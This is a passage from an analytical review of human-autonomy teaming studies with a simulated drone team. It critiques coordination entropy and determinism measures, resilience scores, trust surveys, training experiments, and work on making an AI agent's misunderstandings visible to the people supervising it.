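Here l is the length of a run, P(l) is how often runs of that length occur, m is the shortest run that counts as a pattern, and N is the length of the series. If m is 2, the photographer's determinism is (2 × 7 + 4 × 1) ÷ (1 × 9 + 2 × 7 + 4 × 1) = 18 ÷ 27, or 67%. A score of 0% means no pattern repeats, and 100% means the series repeats perfectly. For a whole team, two minutes match only if each of the three members did the same thing in both minutes.

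This coding ignores how many messages a person sends in a minute and what they say. A photographer who types "Go back to H-area" once in a minute gets a 1, and so does one who types it six times or types something irrelevant. A seven-minute failure produces only seven entries per person. Silence also counts as a pattern, so in the agent team that the *Evolution* paper uses as its example from the second experiment, determinism tended to be high when all three members had stopped writing.

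### Entropy: how many different states a team goes through

Entropy measures variety. The computer records the state of the system every second, works out the proportion of time (p) that the system spent in each state during a short window, and calculates:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

If nothing changes during an eight-second window, the entropy is 0. In routine flight, the drone might fly steadily for all eight seconds, with nobody typing for six of them and the photographer adjusting the camera for the other two. The entropy is then −(0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25), or 0.81 bits. If the pilot leaves early, the drone might turn for two seconds, turn for two more while the photographer adjusts the camera, turn for another two while the photographer sends a message, and fly straight again for the last two. These four states are equally common, so the entropy is −(4 × 0.25 × log₂ 0.25), or 2 bits.

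The drone researchers use a 120-second window that moves forward one second at a time. They call a rise in entropy "reorganisation". In *Evaluating sociotechnical dynamics in a simulated remotely-piloted aircraft system*, Gorman, Demir and colleagues (2019) applied this method separately to different layers of the system, an approach they call layered dynamics. They used it to trace four unplanned failures of an autonomous pilot. Grimm and colleagues (2023) used 39 signals in three layers.

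| Layer | Signals | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 9 | Who sends messages to whom, and when the recipient reads them |
| Controls | 21 | Changes to the pilot's flight controls, the photographer's camera and the navigator's route |
| Vehicle | 9 | The aircraft's speed, altitude, heading, fuel and so on |

The computer sorts each signal into one of a few categories. Speed, for instance, can be rising, falling, constant or in an alarm state. The categories of all 39 signals in a given second together make up the state of the whole system. Even with only two categories per signal, there would be about 550 billion possible states. But a 120-second window can contain at most 120 of them, so its entropy cannot exceed 6.9 bits.

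*Modeling Human-Autonomy Team Coordination using Layered Dynamics* (Gorman, 2021) uses a principle from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby to explain why variety in a team's coordination should rise when something goes wrong. The principle is that, to stay effective, a team must be able to produce at least as much variety in its coordination as its environment demands. For example, a team that knows only the routine sequence of information, negotiation and feedback has no response to a pilot that skips a step.

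Grimm and colleagues also measure novelty. A program predicts the next 20 seconds of the entropy curve from similar stretches earlier in the mission, and the size of its error shows how unusual the team's behaviour has become. The error doesn't show whether entropy was higher or lower than predicted, so a team that suddenly falls silent may score as high as one that starts doing many new things.

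### Whether moderately stable teams do best

The drone researchers' main claim about these patterns is that teams do best when their coordination is neither too rigid nor too variable, which they call metastable. Demir, Likens and colleagues (2019), in *Team Coordination and Effectiveness in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, base this claim on the second experiment. Teams with the ACT-R agent were rigid, teams with a novice pilot were unstable, and teams with the expert pilot were in between and had the best performance and team situation awareness. Demir, Cooke and Amazeen (2018), in *A conceptual model of team dynamical behaviors and performance in human-autonomy teaming*, add a study of pairs of people searching for victims in Minecraft, and describe the relationship between stability and performance as an inverted U. They expect training and more flexible agents to bring teams closer to the middle.

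The *Evolution* paper gives determinism scores for seven example teams.

| Experiment | Example team | Determinism | The researchers' description |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Knew the pilot was human | 46% | Less predictable |
| First | Believed the pilot was a machine | 77.6% | More predictable |
| Second | Novice pilot | 34% | Unstable |
| Second | Expert pilot | 47% | Metastable |
| Second | Agent pilot | 52% | Rigid |
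| Third, mission 10 | High-performing | 48% | More rigid |
| Third, mission 10 | Low-performing | 54% | Less rigid |

A score in the high forties can therefore count as less predictable, metastable or more rigid, because each label is relative to the other scores in the same experiment. Nobody has specified a range that a team should aim for.

The inverted U in the second experiment also depends heavily on the expert teams. Without them, only a rigid group and an unstable group would remain, with similar mission scores. The expert teams had the most skilful pilot, so they might have done best at any level of determinism. A better test would compare teams with the same type of pilot to see whether those in the middle of the range did better than those at either end.

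Using entropy, Grimm and colleagues found a different pattern in the same experiment (*Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, 2018). The expert teams reorganised more in all three layers and adapted to more roadblocks, while the agent teams reorganised less. The novice teams reorganised their controls and vehicle a good deal but their communication less, so they were the most variable teams by determinism but not by communication entropy. One measure uses the chat minute by minute and the other second by second, and apparently they can rank teams differently.

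The best level of stability may also depend on what has gone wrong. In the third experiment, Demir and colleagues (2021) examined how often teams recovered from failures and how this related to three features of their messaging, including determinism and the length of the longest repeated pattern. Teams with very long repeated patterns tended to recover from more autonomy failures, but longer patterns were associated with recovering from fewer automation failures. This fits the idea that teams need persistence to overcome autonomy failures and adaptation to overcome automation failures, since someone who persists by sending the pilot the same altitude every minute produces a very regular log.

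The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Demir and colleagues averaged the messaging measures over whole sessions, so the regular patterns may not have occurred during the failures. The regressions also appear to use 88 observations, one per participant per session, but 22 teams in two sessions produced only 44 separate chat records. Counting each record twice would make the results look more certain than they are.

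David, Hoogeboom and colleagues (2026), in *Coordination Restructuring in Team Training*, used moving-window entropy to study emergency medical teams before and after training. High-performing teams switched more often between ordered and disordered coordination, and spent more time in the ordered kind. Such a team could have a moderate average score even if its coordination was never moderately ordered. The equivalent in the drone task would be to follow the routine closely at most targets and abandon it quickly when the pilot leaves early, which is a more useful goal than a particular determinism score.

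### Two teams in the tenth mission

The researchers looked more closely at one high-performing and one low-performing team in mission 10. Every member of the high-performing team wrote more often during the display failure, the autonomy failure and the hijacking, and the team overcame all three. The low-performing team is the one whose navigator sent nothing during the autonomy failure. Its members wrote more during the display failure, the only one of the three they overcame.

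That silence isn't enough to explain the team's failure to correct the pilot, because the photographer could have done so alone. We can't tell from the message times whether the navigator missed the problem or left it to the photographer.

The accounts also disagree about which team was more rigid. The *Evolution* paper defines higher determinism as more rigid communication and reports 48% for the better team and 54% for the weaker one, yet it describes the better team's communication as more rigid. Demir and colleagues (2021) report 56% for the better team and 51% for the weaker one, apparently for the same two teams. Those figures would match the *Evolution* paper's description of the better team but would contradict its conclusion that teams overcame more failures when they were more flexible.

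Other measures of the two teams point the opposite way. The better team's longest repeated pattern lasted four minutes and the weaker team's lasted six, so Demir and colleagues consider the better team less stable. *The Complex Dynamics of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Grimm, Demir and colleagues, 2018) also found the high-performing team more flexible, based on entropy. A gap of five or six percentage points between two hand-picked teams would be weak evidence even if everyone agreed on its direction. The chat record of who stopped writing and when is more informative than either percentage.

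### Timing a response and scoring a recovery

Grimm and colleagues (2023) focus more on how soon a team reorganises than on how much. They measure the time from the start of each failure until entropy or novelty first rises above a threshold, until it peaks, and until it is last above the threshold. They use these three times to represent reacting, adapting and recovering. For example, if the pilot leaves H-area early, a team's communication entropy might cross the threshold after 70 seconds, peak at 95 and fall below it for the last time at 130.

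The researchers set the threshold at the upper edge of a 99% confidence interval, calculated from the readings during that same failure. They chose this method so that every failure would yield all three times. Even a team that never notices the failure therefore gets a "reaction time", because some moment in those seven minutes will have been busier than the rest.

They also calculate a "ground truth resilience score" by subtracting a team's target processing efficiency on the target with the failure from its efficiency on the next target. Here are three hypothetical teams.

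| Team | Failure target | Next target | Recovery score | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 950 | 350 | The failure hurt the team, which then recovered |
| B | 900 | 950 | 50 | The failure hardly affected the team |
| C | 500 | 520 | 20 | The team did badly at both targets |

Team A has by far the highest score, although most people would rather fly with team B. Teams B and C have similar scores for opposite reasons. Anyone using the score therefore also has to look at the two efficiencies.

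When Grimm and colleagues did this, they classified 29 teams as usually doing well at both targets, like team B, and 19 as usually doing badly at both, like team C. Nine usually did badly at the failure target and then recovered, and none usually did well and then badly. These figures add up to 57, although the two experiments had only 52 teams, so teams that tied between two categories may have been counted twice.

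A negative correlation between the recovery score and efficiency on the failure target is also built in, because the score subtracts that efficiency from another. If the two efficiencies were unrelated and equally variable, the correlation would be −1/√2, or about −0.71. The observed correlations were −0.63 in the first of the two experiments, and −0.67 and −0.76 for two kinds of failure in the second. Grimm and colleagues take them as a sign that most teams were either robust or good at recovering, but unrelated efficiencies would produce similar values.

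For the same reason, slower teams could be expected to have higher recovery scores, and they often did, with correlations of up to 0.52. A slow response lowers efficiency on the failure target, which leaves more room for improvement on the next one.

### What the times predicted

The 2023 paper analyses the experiment with 19 scheduled failures and a later one in which 30 teams received different kinds of training. The later experiment added failures that combined a display fault with an early departure, cut off the photographer's messages to the pilot, or gradually shut down everyone's screens. The table lists the statistically significant correlations between the three times and performance. A negative correlation means that faster teams tended to do better.

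| Failure | Efficiency at the failure target | Overcame the failure | Mission score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: automation | None | 0.15 to 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.21 |
| First experiment: autonomy | −0.24 to −0.33 | −0.16 | None |
| Second experiment: automation | −0.28 to −0.29 | None | None |
| Second experiment: autonomy | None | None | 0.26 to 0.33 |
| Second experiment: combined | −0.52 | −0.37 to −0.43 | −0.36 to −0.37 |
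| Second experiment: messages cut | None | None | None |
| Second experiment: screens shut down | −0.39 to −0.40 | None | None |
| Second experiment: hijacking | −0.41 to −0.43 | −0.36 to −0.47 | −0.44 to −0.53 |

Efficiency at the failure target had the most consistent relationship with response speed. Wherever the correlation was significant, faster teams were more efficient. The mission score was much less consistent. It was higher for teams that responded faster to the hijacking, but also for teams that responded more slowly to the second experiment's autonomy failures. In the first experiment, teams that responded more slowly to display failures were slightly more likely to overcome them.

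The result most relevant to an agent's misunderstandings did not replicate. In the first experiment, teams whose vehicle layer responded sooner to an autonomy failure were more efficient, with correlations of −0.32 to −0.33, which would account for about 11% of the variation. The second experiment found no such link for ordinary autonomy failures. With only about 60 of these failures to analyse, it would probably have detected a real link of that size, but it could have missed one.

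The large number of tests is another reason for caution. Grimm and colleagues calculated 192 correlations for the first experiment and found 32 significant, when about 10 would be expected by chance. If they ran the same tests on all six kinds of failure in the second experiment, they calculated 576 correlations, of which about 29 would be significant by chance. The paper lists 41. The tests overlap, so this comparison is rough, but the second experiment provides much weaker support than its larger correlations suggest. Grimm and colleagues concentrated on correlations stronger than 0.3 to reduce the risk of false positives. That helps less in the second experiment, where some failures had only 20 to 30 observations, so few that chance alone can produce a correlation of 0.4.

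The correlations also appeared in different places, mainly in the vehicle layer and the system as a whole in the first experiment, and in every layer in the second. Grimm and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to predict which layer will matter for a given failure. The layers are not fully separate either. *Exploring Dynamic Influences on Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, which used layer entropy to predict trust, had to combine some layers because they overlapped so much.

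The three times provide less separate information than their names suggest. For efficiency in the combined failure, for example, the correlations were −0.522 for first reaction, −0.522 for the peak and −0.524 for settling. Other sets of three are nearly as close. This is probably because the curve usually crosses the threshold, peaks and drops back within a short period, so all three times mark when the main burst of activity happened.

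The amount of reorganisation gave clearer results. In both experiments, entropy was higher during failures than in routine flight, and in the first it was higher for autonomy failures than for automation failures. However, high-performing and low-performing teams increased their entropy by similar amounts. *Layered Dynamics and System Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams Under Degraded Conditions* (Grimm, Demir and colleagues, 2019), an earlier analysis of the first experiment, did link higher communication and vehicle entropy to better adaptation. The 2023 result suggests that failures make nearly every team's behaviour more varied, whether or not the team is coping.

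### Awareness or only activity

Some of the entropy in a burst comes from the failure itself, which an experimenter produces by following the script. A burst therefore does not show that anyone has understood the problem. When the pilot leaves H-area early, the heading changes and the flight controls move, so the vehicle and controls layers change even if the photographer and navigator have noticed nothing. When the pilot keeps asking for information it has already received, its questions alone change the communication layer.

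This affects the most relevant correlation in the first experiment, between the timing of the vehicle layer and efficiency. The drone's movements determine how long it spends inside the target's radius, which directly affects efficiency. A drone that turns back sooner could therefore produce both an earlier burst of vehicle entropy and a better efficiency score. The correlation may partly reflect how quickly the photographer sent the order, but it is a poor measure of when the photographer noticed the problem.

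As with CAST, a photographer can be aware of a problem without leaving a trace in the records, for example by seeing that the drone is too low and waiting for it to climb. But a photographer who misunderstands the situation, blames the camera and tries one setting after another will raise the entropy of the controls layer. The records therefore can't show whether a person who noticed a deviation also attributed it to the agent.

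The theory of interactive team cognition justifies these measures better than it justifies the overcome score, because the measures at least record changes in coordination. But entropy can be the same whether team members are coordinating a response or getting in each other's way.

Researchers could use the existing data to remove some of the ambiguity. Gorman shows that researchers can filter out one member's signals to see how much that member contributes. If they filtered out the pilot's and the vehicle's signals, any early change would have to come from the navigator or photographer. They could then check whether the messages sent at that moment mention the pilot's mistake.

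### Whether the measures could raise an alarm

Developers want to use these measures while a team is working. In *Dynamical analysis in real time*, Gorman, Hessler and colleagues continuously updated their estimates across windows of different sizes to detect disturbances in team communication. *Measuring Real-Time Team Cognition During Team Training* (Gorman, Grimm and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar method for training exercises. The *Bio-behavioral Team Dynamics Measurement System* (2025), developed for a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, calculates moving-window entropy from brain activity, heartbeat, breathing, eye movements and speech to give instructors an automatic assessment of a team.

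The 2023 drone analysis could not serve as a live alarm as it stands, because calculating its threshold requires readings from the whole failure. The researchers also already knew when each failure began. A live system would need a threshold based on earlier routine flight. If entropy exceeded that threshold 1% of the time when nothing was wrong, the alarm would sound for 24 seconds in every 40-minute mission, possibly in several bursts. A busy target or a change of route might set it off more often. Grimm and colleagues do not report how often their measures would give a false alarm or miss a failure.

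The entropy measure is also slow to react. Each reading summarises two minutes, so a sudden change affects it gradually, and a drone that leaves early may be out of range before the reading has risen much. A shorter window would react faster but would also respond to more harmless changes.

The most serious problem is that the alarm depends on something unusual happening, so it would be least likely to help when the team's awareness was worst. Suppose the pilot misreads the photographer's request and flies steadily at 2,000 feet, and nobody notices. The aircraft behaves normally, the chat continues as usual and entropy stays low. Entropy may rise once the photographer starts sending corrections, but by then the photographer has noticed the mistake and doesn't need the alarm.

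A direct check would work better for failures that designers can anticipate. A program could warn the team whenever the drone leaves a target before the photographer has reported a good picture, or whenever its altitude differs from the one in the chat. Entropy might be more useful for failures that they don't foresee, although it would show only that something had changed. It could also help instructors after a mission by marking unusual moments in the recording. Gorman's proposed system links its measurements to video and audio playback, so an instructor could go straight to the minute when the navigator stopped writing and look for the reason.

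## Trust surveys and training experiments

A navigator may stop messaging the pilot out of too much trust, because everything seems to be going well, or out of too little, because the pilot has ignored four messages and a fifth looks pointless. The drone researchers couldn't distinguish these cases by message times alone, so they also asked people about trust.

The National Academies committee uses Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is. Too much trust mainly harms the early steps of a correction, because a photographer who is sure that the pilot is flying at the requested altitude has little reason to check. Too little trust makes people less likely to persist, since few will keep repeating an order to a teammate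 they think will never follow it.

Johnson and colleagues point out that only the pilot can fly the aircraft, so people who lose trust in the pilot must either keep relying on it or give up on the target. Calibrated trust would probably matter more on a team where someone else could take over the controls, because people would have to decide when to do so.

### What people thought of the pilot

In the experiment with 19 scheduled failures, the navigators and photographers answered 25 questions about trust after the fourth and tenth missions. McNeese, Demir and colleagues report in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) that people trusted each other more than they trusted the pilot.

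| Statement (paraphrased) | About the pilot | About the human teammate |
|---|---|---|
| I wish I had a good way to keep an eye on this teammate | 4.18 | 3.30 |
| I would give this teammate a task critical to me without monitoring it | 2.67 | 3.63 |
| I would let this teammate have complete control over my task | 2.30 | 2.91 |
| I would give this teammate the benefit of the doubt about motives | 3.21 | 3.76 |

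The paper describes the five-point scale in two opposite ways, once with 1 as strong agreement and once with 5. The paper's conclusions hold only if 5 means strong agreement. Otherwise people would have trusted the failing pilot more than each other, which is hard to believe.

Their main claim about performance is that low-performing teams trusted the pilot less than medium- and high-performing teams did. A journal version, *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2021), repeats the claim. The evidence is thin. The three groups' answers did not differ overall (p = 0.72). They differed on six questions, only one of which concerned the pilot. It asked whether people would tell the pilot about their own mistakes. Low-performing teams averaged 3.31, medium ones 4.35 and high ones 3.79, and only the difference between the low and medium groups was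 significant. With 25 questions and three pairs of groups, chance alone would produce three or four significant differences.

The other five questions concerned the human teammate, so the survey is better evidence that people in low-performing teams had trouble trusting each other. They were more eager to monitor their human partner (4.0, against 2.5 in high-performing teams) and less willing to admit mistakes that could damage their reputation (3.5 against 4.3). That reluctance could make it harder to correct the pilot. If the drone is at the wrong altitude and the photographer won't admit to typing the wrong number, the navigator can't easily tell whether the pilot is at fault.

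McNeese and colleagues leave open whether low trust causes poor performance or results from it. Participants saw their scores after every mission, so teams that did badly had reason to lose confidence.

#### Losing trust while correcting the pilot

Average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 after the fourth mission to 3.54 after the tenth. The decline was borderline significant (p = 0.051), but Demir and colleagues also found a decline (p = 0.033) when they condensed the same 25 questions into a single score for trust in the pilot.

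By the end the pilot had failed nine times and then flown towards enemy territory, so lower trust was reasonable and may even be a sign that people were paying attention. Demir and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Grimm and colleagues in which trust in the pilot fell in high-performing teams but stayed about the same in low-performing ones. People in the best teams also came to enjoy working with the pilot less, with agreement falling from 3.19 to 2.55. However, McNeese and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how their answers changed overall.

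Demir and colleagues also found that people with moderate trust in the pilot belonged to the teams that recovered from the most autonomy failures, while very high or very low trust went with fewer recoveries. The relationship explained 12% of the variation. Trust in the pilot did not predict recovery from automation failures, which makes sense because a blank display does not depend on how well the pilot understands people.

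The theory of calibrated trust predicts this result, but the result has three weaknesses. People rated their trust after the failures, so a team's success in correcting the pilot could have affected the ratings. The analysis also counts each team's recovery score twice, once for each person, as the messaging analysis in the same paper does. "Moderate" only means close to the average of these participants, so an instructor could not use it as a target.

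### Trust and unprompted sharing

Bhatti and colleagues surveyed 30 teams in the later training experiment, first after a mission without failures and again after four missions with failures. They counted how often people pushed information to each teammate. Trust in the pilot fell between the two surveys. They conclude that pushing information was associated with higher trust between people but not with trust in the AI.

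The paper's abstract and detailed results are inconsistent. According to the abstract, people pushed more information to each other during the missions with failures but less to the pilot. In the detailed results, the navigator also pushed significantly more to the pilot, and only the photographer's messages to the pilot did not change significantly (p = 0.06). The detailed results are more reliable, so there is little evidence that people told the pilot less when it was failing. This also weakens the argument that people shared less with the AI pilot because they had learned it was hard to talk to.

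The discussion and results also conflict on trust between people. According to the discussion, this trust tended to rise, but in the results the navigator trusted the photographer more before the failures than after them.

Even without these problems, the conclusion would rest on averages that rose or fell together. Bhatti and colleagues did not test whether the people who pushed the most information also trusted the most. The mission without failures always came first, so practice could explain some of the extra sharing. Bhatti and colleagues acknowledge that trust might increase sharing or the reverse, and that some messages counted as anticipation may have been reactions to trouble.

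That last possibility could explain why sharing and trust moved in opposite directions for the pilot. A photographer who sends the right altitude four times because the drone is too low shares a lot of information, but probably also trusts the pilot less. Bhatti (2021), a master's thesis, considers using sharing to track trust during a mission, because questionnaires measure trust only afterwards or at set times. This could work between people, but a burst of messages to an agent that misunderstands may mean that the sender has stopped trusting it.

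### Three ways to train a team

If trust and timely messages both help people correct an agent, training might improve either. Johnson and colleagues tested this with 60 participants in 30 teams. They planned the training after comparing the three most effective and three least effective teams from the earlier experiment. In that experiment, teams had needed to exchange information quickly when displays failed and to persist when the pilot itself made errors. They reasoned that people would persist only if they trusted the pilot enough not to give up on it, but not so much that they missed the error.

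Ten teams received each kind of training, which consisted of a 30-minute slideshow and a 40-minute practice mission.

| Training | Slideshow | Practice mission |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Controls, roles, the photo sequence and some filler | The pilot waits 60 seconds before sending or requesting key information |
| Coordination | Adds what each teammate can see, and encourages people to share essential information | The pilot waits only 20 seconds, and also follows up sooner |
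| Calibration | Adds that the pilot is still in development, makes mistakes and needs persistence | The pilot is slow to respond, and a researcher tells people to resend the message because it may be malfunctioning |

Coordination training was a short version of the expert pilot condition from the second drone experiment. The researchers expected it to help with automation failures, and calibration training to help with autonomy failures.

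All the teams then flew the same five missions. The first had no failures, and the others had two each.

| Mission | First failure | Second failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Photographer's display loses flight data | Full comprehension failure |
| 3 | Pilot's display loses flight data | Partial comprehension failure |
| 4 | Combined failure: the pilot loses altitude and airspeed data, then leaves before the photo | The photographer cannot send messages to the pilot |
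| 5 | All six screens shut down one after another | Hijacking |

#### Results against the predictions

| Outcome | Predicted benefit from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming automation failures | Coordination training | No difference between the groups (p = 0.85) |
| Overcoming autonomy failures | Calibration training | Coordination training beat control (p = 0.024); calibration training did not help |
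| Anticipation ratio (pushes divided by pulls) | Coordination training | Higher than with control (p = 0.030) or calibration training (p = 0.006) |
| Target processing efficiency | Coordination training | Higher than with control (p = 0.007), but not significantly higher than with calibration training (p = 0.16) |
| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after mission 5 | Calibration training | Higher than with control (p = 0.002) or coordination training (p = 0.049) |
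| Longer trust questionnaire | Calibration training | No significant differences |

Coordination training therefore helped with the failures that it was not designed for, and calibration training did not help with the ones it was.

The result for autonomy failures is based on only 30 failures per group, three for each team. If control teams had overcome 15 of them, coordination-trained teams would have needed to overcome about 23 or 24 to produce a difference this clear. Johnson and colleagues do not report which failures account for the difference, and one of the three was the hijacking, which required a report to Intelligence rather than a message to the pilot. Their earlier paper on the same experiment, *Training and Verbal Communications in Human-Autonomy Teaming under Degraded Conditions* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2020), says the benefit applied to failures of the agent's "cognitive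 capacities", which suggests that the comprehension failures contributed.

The experiment does not show whether coordination training helps people deal with an anticipation failure, for example by making a photographer quicker to write "Go back to H-area" when the pilot leaves a target early. The pilot left a target early only in the combined failure in mission 4, which Johnson and colleagues omitted from their analysis because it mixed two types of failure.

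The efficiency result is also less certain than its p-value suggests. The analysis appears to treat more than 900 target scores as independent observations, but they come from only 30 teams, and a slow team is likely to be slow at many targets.

#### Did people learn from the pilot's example?

Johnson and colleagues propose that the pilot's teammates picked up its habit of sharing information early through entrainment. This experiment is better evidence for entrainment than the one with the ACT-R agent, because after the practice mission every team's pilot followed the same script. But the coordination slideshow also encouraged people to share essential information, so the teammates may have been following that advice. Separating these explanations would require giving some teams the faster pilot without the extra slides.

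It is also unclear how long the habit lasted. The 2021 paper describes a lasting effect on the anticipation ratio, while the 2020 paper found that the extra pushing seemed to fade. Both can be true because pulling also declined in every group. For example, a team that goes from 30 pushes and 20 pulls to 24 pushes and 12 pulls volunteers less information, but its ratio rises from 1.5 to 2. Early messages also raise the ratio in two ways, because a navigator who sends the waypoint details before the pilot's script calls for a question adds a push and avoids a pull.

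#### Was the trust calibrated?

Calibration training was meant to lower people's initial expectations so that later failures would not shock them. The groups' answers to the single trust question differed significantly only after the final mission, when trust had held up better in the calibration group. Johnson and colleagues take this as support for their prediction.

Trust that stays steady may not be well calibrated. By the final questionnaire, the pilot had failed in four missions in a row, so people who still trusted it as much as before might have been underreacting. To show that trust was calibrated, the researchers would have to compare what people expected of the pilot with what it did, for example by asking them before each target how likely the pilot was to fly at the right altitude.

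The longer questionnaire, which had eight questions about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence, did not show the same pattern. The training may have changed people's overall impression of the pilot without changing their view of these qualities. The questions may also be a poor fit for an AI pilot, since they come from research on trust between people in organisations. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) raises this concern about existing trust surveys. Either way, a result on one question that the longer questionnaire did not match is weak evidence that the training affected trust.

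### Why the training helped with the other kind of failure

Johnson and colleagues suggest that coordination training taught little beyond the routine exchange of information. A team can use prompt, ordinary messages to correct a pilot that has misunderstood. But when the photographer's messages stop reaching the pilot, the photographer has to send the altitude through the navigator, which nobody had practised. This explains why the training helped with autonomy failures but not with automation failures.

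People may also have learned persistence from the practice mission. In coordination training, participants spent 40 minutes with a pilot that sent follow-up messages sooner when it got no answer. Participants in calibration training were told to persist but got less useful practice. When the pilot was slow, a researcher told them what was probably wrong and what to do, so they did not have to notice the failure, work out that the pilot was responsible or choose a message. A late reply is also easier to recognise than a pilot flying confidently at the wrong altitude.

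If either explanation is right, coordination-trained people should have sent the pilot more corrections, or sent them sooner, during the failures. Johnson and colleagues report message counts only for whole missions, so the counts can't show whether this happened. Grimm and colleagues calculated recovery times for the same 30 teams, and teams that responded sooner to ordinary autonomy failures were no more likely to overcome them. This result doesn't support either explanation, but the recovery times measure activity anywhere in the system, not just messages to the pilot.

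General speed is a less convincing explanation. Coordination-trained teams handled targets more efficiently than control teams, which might have left them more time for the photo once the pilot was flying correctly. But automation failures also required a good photo within a time limit, and the training gave no advantage with those failures.

The trust ratings suggest that keeping people's trust is not enough to make them good at correcting an agent. The calibration group ended with the highest rating but showed no measurable improvement in recovery. Some of its members may have waited for the pilot to recover on its own, because they had just learned that it was prone to malfunctions. The experiment can't test this, as nobody rated their trust during a failure.

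Chance is also a serious possible explanation for the benefit. The researchers did not predict it, had ten teams per group, and acknowledge that the study may have had too little statistical power for some effects. They compared each kind of training with control on autonomy failures but do not report a direct comparison between the two. The result is a good reason to repeat the experiment, preferably with early departures as a separate failure, but not yet to choose coordination training over calibration training.

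### Making the misunderstanding visible

Training changes the people on the team, but designers can also change the agent so that it tells its teammates what it has understood, how sure it is and what it will do next.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with a puzzle. A person who can see the target pattern describes a piece, and an AI worker has to find it among 24 similar pieces and put it in place. When the worker picks the wrong piece, it makes much the same kind of mistake as a pilot that applies the wrong altitude. The worker, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, often just repeated the person's vague description, so its reply gave no sign of the mistake.

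The researchers showed recorded exchanges to 210 people and asked whether they would accept each move. Each person saw one of five versions.

| What people saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, plus expressions of doubt on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
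| The description, plus expressions of doubt wherever the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| The original message plus a view of the worker's board | 65% | 30% |

People who saw only the original message could not tell correct moves from wrong ones. When they saw a precise description of the move, the equivalent of the pilot writing "H-area, 2,000 feet" before flying there, they accepted fewer wrong moves without rejecting more correct ones. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong moves, even though they could have compared the description with what the person had asked for. Having the pilot repeat its instructions back would therefore catch some misunderstandings but leave many for the photographer to find later.

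Expressions of doubt worked best when the researchers, who knew which moves were wrong, chose where to place them. A real agent wouldn't know this. When the model's own uncertainty determined where the doubts appeared, 69% of them fell on wrong moves. This is hardly better than chance, because the worker was wrong about 64% of the time. Doubts placed on correct moves also reduced acceptance of those moves from 87% to 49%.

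Poelitz and colleagues also found why the models' stated uncertainty was a poor guide. When the right piece was among similar ones, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but stated uncertainty barely changed because the models often chose the wrong piece confidently. An AI drone pilot with two recent altitudes in its chat might make the same kind of mistake. The three models in the study also seldom asked for clarification, doing so after 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions when they saw the pieces as images. Newer models may ask more often and make fewer mistakes.

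The participants judged recordings, and their choices had no effect on the worker. The study therefore measures whether people notice an error and would intervene, but not whether they would persist or succeed.

#### Explaining the agent in advance

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) also casts doubt on confidence displays. Explaining simple features of an automated system's algorithm in the instructions substantially improved the joint performance of people and the system, but showing a valid measure of confidence on each trial did not. Trust correlated only modestly with whether people followed the system's advice, which is another reason not to treat trust ratings as a measure of what people will do.

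This may help explain why calibration training failed. The training told people that the pilot made mistakes, but a photographer could do more with a specific warning, for example that the pilot sometimes applies an altitude to the wrong waypoint. Johnson and colleagues also note that knowing how an algorithm works, and under what conditions, can help people recognise its failures.

Extra information can also make people check less. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) reports that with greater transparency, people decided faster and verified the automation's work less often. This saves effort when the automation is right, but if the pilot displays "photo complete" because it has misunderstood, a navigator who has stopped checking will believe it. People in the same experiment verified more on high-risk missions and were also better at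 rejecting wrong advice on those missions.

Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis of ten studies did not establish that transparency improves performance on average. Different kinds of transparency may have different effects. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier experiments provided transparency information together with a recommendation, which may encourage people to follow the advice instead of using the information to decide for themselves.

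#### Showing what the agent will do next

If the pilot is about to leave early, the photographer needs to know its plan. Recent work on AI agents that operate computers shows that displaying a plan doesn't guarantee that people understand it. In *Plover* (2026), which lets users inspect and edit an agent's plan, people struggled to work out what the agent was going to do. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) had trouble finding errors in long logs of an agent's actions.

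*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that 12 participants found errors faster with a redesigned display of an agent's progress. The difference was about two-thirds of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.65), but its true size is uncertain because there were so few participants.

These users were checking an agent's work on a computer, whereas the photographer has to operate a camera and has only a short time before the drone is out of range. A one-line warning such as "Leaving H-area, no photo reported" would probably help the photographer more than a full plan. The warning should depend on whether the photographer has reported taking the photo, because a pilot that relied on its own record would not send the warning if it had wrongly recorded the photo as taken.

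## Experiments on other tasks, including supervising several agents

A supervisor may watch an agent work correctly for hours before it makes a mistake, and may have no task like the photographer's that the mistake would interrupt. Experiments on other tasks help show whether the drone findings hold in those conditions.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who hand a task to a reliable machine tend to stop watching it closely, so they notice its rare failures late and struggle to take over. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) trace the concern to Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the practice they need to step in when the machine fails.

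In 1995, Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task in which an expert system supported their decisions or made decisions for them. When the system failed, people who had been less involved had lower situation awareness and took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the shift from working through information to passively receiving it.

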